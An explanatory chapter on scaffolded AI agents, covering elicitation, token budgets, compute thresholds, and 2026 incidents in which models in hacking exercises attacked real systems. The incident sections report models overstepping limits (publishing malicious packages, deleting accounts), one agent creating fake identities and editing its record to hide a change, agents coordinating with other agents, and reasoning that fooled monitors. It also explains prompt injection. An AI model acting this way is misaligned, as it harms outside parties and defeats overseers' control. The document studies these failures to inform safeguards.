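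Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 5% of single attempts. An evaluator who runs the task once will probably see a failure. An attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success, and can recognise it without hidden tests because a successful break-in gives access to the system. A single-call test also prevents the model from running a command, reading the error and trying something else.

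### Elicitation and released weights

Elicitation is evaluators' effort to draw out a model's best performance. They may improve the prompt, add tools, build a better scaffold, allow more tokens or train the model further. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance they measure and the performance a determined user could reach.

This gap can grow after the test, when someone invents a better scaffold. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can watch for misuse, restrict access and test again. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it in any scaffold, including one invented after release, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

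A developer can ask skilled testers to act as attackers and treat their results as an upper limit on the danger. But Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that no team of testers can substitute for the entire machine-learning research community, which may keep improving scaffolds for an open model. It suggests forecasting these improvements and monitoring them as they arrive.

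### Measuring gains in training compute

Ten points on a maths benchmark and ten points on a coding benchmark are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute *C* performs as well with an enhancement as a model trained with compute *C′* performs without it, the gain is

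$$\frac{C'}{C}$$

For example, GPT-3.5 running in LATS, the tree-search agent described above, beat GPT-4 with a basic prompt on HumanEval. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 had taken ten times as much compute to train, so LATS improved GPT-3.5 by more than a tenfold increase in training compute would have. Running LATS took about 80 times as much compute as generating a single answer.

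| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Running cost, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| LATS on HumanEval | Over 10 | None | About 80 |
| Web browser for answering questions | Over 13 | About 0.01% | 1 |
| Trained verifier choosing among 100 maths solutions | Over 26 | About 0.05% | 200 |

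Most of the enhancements studied had a gain above 5, and any extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Many more organisations can afford to enhance a frontier model than the few that can afford to train one.

The individual figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and the papers they drew on may have reported results on benchmarks that favored their methods. Some of the models compared also differed in more than training compute. The estimate of about 400 for LATS on HotpotQA shows how unreliable the method can be. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 15 points with about ten times the compute, and LATS beat ReAct by 39 points, so the calculation was $10^{39/15} \approx 400$. This assumes that a straight line through two data points continues far beyond them.

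A large gain can also mean that extra training does little for the benchmark. The measure has no meaning for many agent tasks, since no amount of training lets a single call browse the web. Gains on one task also may not carry over to others, as when a calculator improves a model's arithmetic but not its programming.

One also cannot multiply the gains from several enhancements to get their combined effect. Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns but had too little data to measure them. Their estimates are good evidence that cheap additions can matter a great deal, but they don't reliably show how much a particular scaffold adds to a current model.

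### How much the scaffold matters

METR (2024) measured the effect of its own elicitation work on 195 tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering questions with a web browser. In METR's basic scaffold, the version of GPT-4 that had only learned to predict text succeeded 5% of the time. OpenAI's further training raised this to 30%. METR then added better tools and had the model propose eight actions at each step so that a trained scorer could pick one. This raised the success rate to 38%, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

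METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has trained it well for agent work, but it had tried only some of the available techniques and could not change the weights freely. Poor scaffolds had a clearer effect. AutoGPT and a public version of ReAct both did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model.

The size of the effect varies across newer comparisons. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve browsing, reading files and reasoning. One scaffold was a plain ReAct loop, another wrote a full plan before acting, and the third used a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst, while the gap for GPT-5.5 was 6 points.

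Among the Claude models, the most capable one gained the most on the harder tasks, contrary to Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures halves it to 14. The ReAct loop also used a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, and all the models ran with reasoning switched off.

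METR (2026) found almost no benefit from two scaffolds that companies had built for their own models. It tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a plain ReAct loop, and GPT-5 in Codex and in METR's own scaffold. When METR repeatedly resampled the results to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code beat the ReAct loop in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat METR's scaffold in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The commercial scaffolds may have done worse because they ran without a person. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, sometimes ended by offering further help, although no user was present.

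The choice of scaffold can still affect an attacker's costs. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, changing the scaffold moved a model's pass rate by no more than 8 points but changed the tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40. An attacker with a fixed budget could try many more targets by choosing a scaffold that uses fewer tokens.

### How much the budget matters

Evaluators usually stop an agent after a fixed number of tokens or steps. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular tested whether these limits hide cyber capabilities. Models released since November 2025 benefited from limits 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after it raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. A run with the larger limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which is cheap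 for an attacker. Evaluators pay more because they must run many tasks several times each.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' 80% time horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14. Tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

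The budget also changes how fast AI appears to be improving. For models released over the past year, the trend in cyber horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the horizon doubled every five months at the smaller budget, it would double about every three at the larger one.

Other kinds of task benefit less evenly. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models much larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. The agents could also summarise their earlier work and submit repeatedly. The table compares the score at the top of the usual range of budgets with the score at the new limit, averaged over the models:

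| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | New limit | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

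The gains in software work are small partly because evaluators already use generous token limits there. AISI found an improvement of about 25% on the same two software benchmarks when the limit rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. HealthBench is a better example of extra budget not helping, since its limit rose more than 600-fold. The FrontierMath gain is uncertain because the test had only 12 problems and the models differed widely.

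### When more attempts do not help

The scores in the table are based on each run's best submission, even if the model later replaced it with a worse one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

Whether to count only the best submission depends on the danger. Someone attacking a computer can usually see which attempt worked, but a person who asks for help with a dangerous laboratory procedure may get one correct answer among twenty and have no easy way to identify it. In that case, a score that counts any success is a warning of what the model can produce, but it overstates what the user can achieve.

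Telling the models whether each answer was correct helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where they had no tools for checking their work. Repeated submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 points without it. On TerminalBench, the feedback made no significant difference to final success, probably because an agent at a command line can already see much of what its actions do.

Some failures remain at any budget because the model can't do part of the task. On the simulated network attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress well before the limit of 100 million tokens, apparently because the remaining steps were too hard for it. When METR gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code 32 million tokens instead of 8 million, the model's time horizon on METR's tasks, which are mostly software work, barely changed.

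Better models may need less help from the scaffold, as the comparisons of coding agents suggested, but tests with small budgets could still miss some of what they can do. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, solving harder tasks more reliably. A simple scaffold with a large budget may therefore reveal more about a current model than an elaborate scaffold with a small one.

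### Safety margins

Evaluators can't test every future scaffold, so they try to allow for later improvements. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) asks for a score that reflects what the model could do after a plausible amount of further enhancement. Evaluators improve their methods on one set of tasks and measure the result on another, which keeps them from tuning the scaffold to the final test.

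Anthropic's 2023 safety policy built a safety margin into its scoring. As Davidson and colleagues describe it, a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time, and reached the threshold for concern if it passed half of the tasks. A model with a 10% success rate has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 independent attempts, so the rule counted tasks that a model could complete with a modest loop.

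The margin works only if the test allows enough tokens. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Under the 10% rule, this model would pass the task only with the larger budget.

Later policies addressed scaffolds more directly. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy required testers to consider the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. It also required a new assessment after six months' worth of such improvements had accumulated. OpenAI's safety reports from 2025 describe its test results as a lower bound on ability, because longer runs or different scaffolds could bring out more.

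METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, used another kind of margin by assuming rapid progress over the next six months. METR judged that even then the risk from the threats it studied would be low. It relied partly on OpenAI's statements about how it had trained the model and drawn out its abilities, and METR could not rule out a sudden breakthrough. Six months is a reasonable margin if a developer will test again before it runs out. It offers less protection for an open-weight model, which people may still be running years later.

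AISI now tests each model at several budgets and checks whether it is still solving new tasks when the budget runs out. If it is, the score is a lower limit on the model's ability. This is more informative than adding a fixed margin to a single score, because how much a larger budget would raise the score depends on the task and the model.

### Rules based on training compute

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need closer oversight. The EU AI Act sets a threshold of $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, and California's SB 53 uses $10^{26}$. These rules are simple to apply and spare most developers from regulation. But they count the compute used for training, so running a finished model in a loop doesn't add to the total.

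Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that this weakens the link between the threshold and the danger. In his example, a model trained with $10^{24}$ operations performs like one trained with $10^{27}$ when it uses 10,000 times as much compute to answer.

The example is possible but uncertain. Ord cites an estimate that using ten times more compute when running a model improves performance as much as using 3 to 10 times more compute to train it. If that rate held for four successive tenfold increases, the combined improvement would match that from $3^4 = 81$ to $10^4 = 10{,}000$ times more training compute. The smaller model would perform like one trained with between $8 \times 10^{25}$ and $10^{28}$ operations. That whole range is above the EU threshold, but the low end is below California's.

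Ord also notes that the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases, so the rate may not hold that far. With 10,000 times the compute, a task that normally costs 1 cent would cost $100, which is too expensive for most everyday uses but affordable for someone who needs only a few dangerous answers. For the same reason, Ord expects that running models with much more compute will make stolen or open weights less valuable for large-scale work, while bringing more models within reach of an attacker with a few specific tasks.

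Ord does not conclude that governments should drop training-compute thresholds, since the models with the most training compute are still likely to be the most capable and also benefit from loops. One option is to add a second, lower threshold for models trained to use a lot of compute when answering, though this would complicate the rules. Another is to regulate models by their measured abilities, using tests with large budgets. The EU's AI Office can already designate models based on their capabilities, and the code of practice for the AI Act requires developers to account for compute at the time of use, but SB 53 does not allow a switch to capability thresholds.

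*The Inference Gap*, by Caparelli Piochi, takes up Ord's argument and proposes reforms to rules centred on training. Regulators testing abilities would still have to judge which scaffold and budget to use, and the AISI results show that this choice can move a model across a threshold.

### Cheap open models in real attacks

Attackers are already running models in loops. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. The NCSC explained that attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap, capable open models or with illegally resold access to other models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Many of the tools began as software for testing an organisation's own defences.

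The NCSC's description closely matches the advantages of a loop. The tools worked faster than people without them, searched more thoroughly, learned immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run on a large scale. A safety test that called each of the same models only once would have missed these advantages.

The attacks exploited known weaknesses using techniques that typical attackers already had, not the new abilities that many safety tests look for, and they were noisy enough to be easy to detect. According to the NCSC, good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The NCSC's observations don't show how much of the effect came from loops and how much from better or cheaper models. They show that a model can add to the danger by making ordinary attacks cheaper and more persistent, even if it never solves the hardest task in an evaluation.

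## Mistakes and oversight when a loop acts in the world

The attackers in those cases meant to do damage, but an agent can also do damage that nobody intended, because its failed attempts have effects outside the loop. When the leap-year loop wrote a wrong program, the only consequence was another call. An agent that deletes the wrong records or sends a message to the wrong person may have no way to undo the mistake.

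Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, does lasting harm with probability *q* and otherwise fails harmlessly. An agent that keeps trying until it either succeeds or does harm will do harm with probability

$$\frac{q}{p+q}$$

If *q* is 2%, the results are:

| Chance of success per attempt | Success within ten attempts | Harm within ten attempts | Harm with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
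| 20% | 83% | 8% | 9% |
| 1% | 9% | 18% | 67% |
| 0% (impossible task) | 0% | 18% | 100% |

Letting an agent keep trying is fairly safe if it can do the task, but dangerous if it can't. The risk may also grow during a run, because an agent that has tried every permitted method has mostly forbidden ones left.

### Agents that left their exercises

Several agents did this in 2026. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. Each model was working on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of data. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. No prompt specified which systems the model could attack, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off.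 The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

| Model | What went wrong with the exercise | How the model explained the outside systems | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It found a way onto the internet early on | A simulated internet | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down after 24 hours | A replica of the internet | Broke into one outside system, then stopped when it recognised a real company |
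| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not find the data on the intended target | A real company taking part in the exercise | In the worst run, downloaded user data and deleted an account |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke its own target by accident | Part of the exercise | Took control of an outside system and read one person's private information |

The Opus 4.6 case shows how a harmless mistake can lead to a harmful one. The model gave its target machine an address that another machine was already using, which made the target unreachable. It recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to end the run, but the command did not work. It tried to give up seven more times, but between attempts it kept looking for the target and ended up on someone else's machine.

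AISI's *Incident Report* describes a separate incident in July. AISI ran seven models on simulated networks, 122 runs in all, and deliberately gave them internet access so they could download tools. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. Nine of those runs were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

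In the worst run, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the change, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to conclude that the exercise had no permitted solution. That can't fully explain the violations, because agents also broke the limits when they had the instructions they needed.

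### Evidence that the models explained away

Mythos 5 could tell real systems from simulated ones when nothing depended on the answer. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly treated about 1% of them as real, described 72% as part of the simulation, and did not address the question for the rest.

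A small calculation shows how an early conclusion can survive so much contrary evidence. Suppose an agent is 80% sure it is in a simulation, which is odds of 4 to 1. A result four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation should lower the odds to 1 to 1, and a second such result should lower them to 1 to 4, or a 20% chance. But if the agent treats every realistic detail as the work of a careful exercise designer, each result seems equally likely either way and the odds stay at 4 to 1.

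Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model settled on its plan, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers. The share fell to roughly 15% by about action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package at around action 1,400.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It said in 89% of answers that its target was a real company, but in 75% it also said it had permission to attack. When the investigators asked who had given that permission, it admitted every time that nobody had.

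Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly in pursuit of a narrow task. In its four cases, it found no goals beyond the assigned exercises and no attempt to hide evidence. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in AISI's own investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, and called the pattern "motivated reasoning". For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though human programmers who use such assistants keep the same file. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found favoured carrying on, and less capable Claude models produced fewer of them, so lack of ability is an unlikely cause.

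### What the replays showed

Both teams restarted the models partway through the incidents, changed some of the evidence and watched what the models did next. Another model simulated the tool results, so nothing reached the internet.

Adding signs that the internet was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote much more than what it did. Just before it committed to its plan, such signs raised from about 11% to 88% the share of replays in which it noted that the target might be real. It acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays either way. Only a plain statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, and in 22% of the replays with that statement, it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

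Järviniemi and colleagues edited the summary that the agent reads after its context window fills up. When asked after about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the attacks to 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

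Five of the other six models in this comparison, all except Claude Opus 5.5, also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap.

In a replay, the model begins with a history of its own misconduct, which may make further misconduct more likely, so both teams also built exercises from scratch. Mythos 5 did worst in both sets. It tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of the institute's runs and took some severely harmful action in 82% of Anthropic's hacking exercises.

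The newer models are harder to judge. Opus 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of the institute's runs but took a severely harmful action in 31% of Anthropic's. Anthropic counted more kinds of action, and its automated tester tried to provoke them. Newer Claude models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, so some of their better behaviour may come from recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, might behave better on the real internet than it did in testing. It tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it also stated, correctly, that its tool results were made up.

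### Drift and lost instructions

Over a long run, an agent can move away from what its user wanted, which researchers call goal drift. In these incidents, the models were still pursuing the goal they were given but no longer kept within its limits. Opus 4.7 spent about its first 1,800 actions on the right target, then widened its search to anything that seemed to belong to the fictional company. It was still looking for the same hidden data when it attacked a real company with nearly the same name.

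A limit can also lose its force while it is still in the context window. Anthropic replayed Mythos 5 from points close to its harmful actions and inserted a user message that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The effect depended on how recently the message had appeared:

| Model turns since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
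| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Three turns is a short time in a run of almost 1,900 actions. The investigators suspect momentum, meaning the model's recent activity makes more of the same likely. That would resemble the running-total experiment, in which wrong totals in the history led to more wrong totals.

A scaffold can repeat the limits at the end of every prompt, which adds only a few tokens. This seems worth doing, but even when the reminder was most recent, it failed in one replay out of ten, and a long run may contain many chances to fail.

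Summaries can make an agent more or less likely to acknowledge that its actions may have real-world effects. In the Mythos 5 run, the model almost stopped acknowledging possible effects after the first summary, but the rate jumped to about 40% after the second. A scaffold that keeps the user's limits in a separate, unedited block prevents summaries from dropping them, but the model may still disobey them, as happened in the three attacks that followed an explicit prohibition.

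When a model finally acts on evidence, that may also be luck. The internal research model stopped when it recognised a real company, but in replays from that point it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further ten actions had the same independent chance, the model would need about 120 more actions to have an even chance of stopping. If the chances were not independent, it might never have stopped.

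### Hostile instructions in the feedback

Outside feedback helps an agent because it can change what the agent does next, but this also means that someone who controls part of the feedback can use it to influence the agent. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, a file or a tool's output. For example, an agent comparing hotel reviews might open a page that tells AI assistants to send their user's booking details to a certain address. The scaffold adds the page to the prompt like any other observation. Developers train models to follow users' instructions and treat such text as data, but both arrive as tokens in the same context window, so the separation is learned and can fail.

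Memory makes the problem last longer. If the agent copies a hostile line from a page into its notes, that line will be in the input of every later call that includes the notes, even after the page has left the context.

Agents can also write such instructions. In the July incident, Mythos 5 planted some where it expected other people's AI coding tools to read them. UK AISI also reports that one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, with directions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used what it had left, so runs that were supposed to be independent shared information through the internet.

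An agent can't protect itself by ignoring everything it reads, because some of what it reads will be legitimate warnings. When Anthropic added a banner to the real company's system saying access was not permitted, Opus 4.7 engaged with the system in 23% of replays, down from 69%, and most of the remaining engagement was reading. A note from the operator forbidding access stopped the model completely. Backing off was the right response to the banner, which was text from a stranger's server. An agent should accept a stranger's request to stop much more readily than a stranger's request to do something new, since stopping rarely does lasting harm. But an attacker could still use false warnings to keep the agent from doing its job.

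### Reading what the agent writes

In 2023, when AutoGPT was new, some researchers expected loops to make AI safer. Seth Herd, in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, pointed out that an agent built from a language model writes its plans and steps in ordinary language, so people can read them and notice a bad plan before the agent carries it out. Beren Millidge treated scaffolded models as a kind of computer that runs programs in natural language. A single call to a larger network could do the same work while leaving people far less to inspect.

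The 2026 investigations support part of this argument. Every replay depended on a saved transcript, and Järviniemi and colleagues write that reading the models' reasoning was crucial to understanding the incident.

But a model's written reasoning can mislead the people who read it. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic's first account of three of the cases, was published in July. It took the models' statements at face value and concluded that they had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. By September, Anthropic considered this claim too strong. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and 27% of answers to a question described as private. When it admitted possible harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled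 back only 7% of the time. Measurements of the model's internal activity gave weak evidence of doubts it had not written down.

Often there is also no written warning of an attack. In the institute's replays, models considered possible harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model.

There is also far too much text for people to review. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed the Opus 4.6 case because the search left out a set of runs with internet access. It then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed the 9.2 million that this scan flagged. At one minute each, a person would need about 77 years of full-time work to review the flagged transcripts.

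Models therefore have to do most of the reading, and an agent's reasoning can mislead them too. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the agent's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When the investigators removed the reasoning, leaving only the actions and tool results, the monitor flagged about 50%. In the internal research model's case, however, the same monitor caught the harm only because the agent had written about it, and flagged nothing in the actions and results.

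Herd's argument is stronger for the record of what an agent did than for the agent's explanation of why. The scaffold can log each command and result itself, so that record doesn't depend on what the agent says. Running the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, would have caught all three cases that Anthropic tested, though this is a small sample. It would also double the cost of monitoring and probably raise more false alarms.

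### Safeguards and their costs

The most dependable safeguards work even when the model is wrong about where it is. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) makes the more general point that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

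Isolation makes agents less useful. A coding agent without internet access can't download a missing library or check current documentation, and a hacking test without it is less like a real attack. UK AISI is now building finer network controls for these exercises, and staff will have to justify internet access each time. A list of approved sites is a reasonable compromise, but someone has to maintain it, and the agent can still affect other people through an approved site that accepts uploads.

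Narrow permissions apply the same idea to files and accounts. An agent that analyses sales needs to read the database but not to change it, and one that drafts emails doesn't need to send them. This also limits the damage from a prompt injection, because the hostile text can only trigger actions the agent is able to take. Narrow permissions take time to set up, and some tasks fail because a permission is missing. The agent should then report the missing permission, but a persistent agent may look for another way to get access.

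A budget limits how long the loop can keep looking. In the example at the start of this section, stopping after ten attempts reduces the risk of harm on an impossible task from 100% to 18%, while success on the easiest task falls only from 91% to 83%. A tight limit hurts long tasks more, and it stops useful work as well as harmful work. The Opus 4.6 run ended when its tokens ran out, but it had already caused harm.

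Agents also need a way to give up. When Anthropic told the internal research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model did so within four turns in every replay that started from the point when its target disappeared. In replays that started later, while the model was working out whether the internet was real, it ended the task within ten turns only 40% of the time. This fits the earlier finding that coding agents cheat less when they can report an impossible task.

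Developers can also train agents to accept a genuine obstacle, but agents that stop too easily are less useful. Anthropic built a few training tasks that rewarded this behaviour, then left them out of the final Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. Staff found the version without them much more usable, but the company now calls the omission a mistake. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, a version trained on more of these tasks averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

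The scaffold can wait for a person's approval before taking actions that nobody can reverse, such as deleting data, paying money or publishing software. Approving all 1,881 actions in the Mythos 5 run would be impractical, since it would take nearly 16 hours at 30 seconds each, and the person would soon stop reading the requests. Claude Code has a mode in which a classifier screens each action and brings in the user after three refusals in a row. The classifier would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, perhaps because that run looked so much like an ordinary exercise.

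The stricter classifiers that guard Anthropic's public models against hacking would have blocked all three of those incidents. But they flagged the exercise instructions before the model had done anything, so nobody could run a hacking test with them switched on.

Monitoring has to happen while the agent is working. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes Ciaran Martin, the first head of the NCSC, on what the summer's incidents at different organisations had in common: "You just don't test without monitoring." UK AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the first alert, but the agents had begun their unsanctioned actions up to three days earlier. The alert came from general network security rather than from anyone watching the test.
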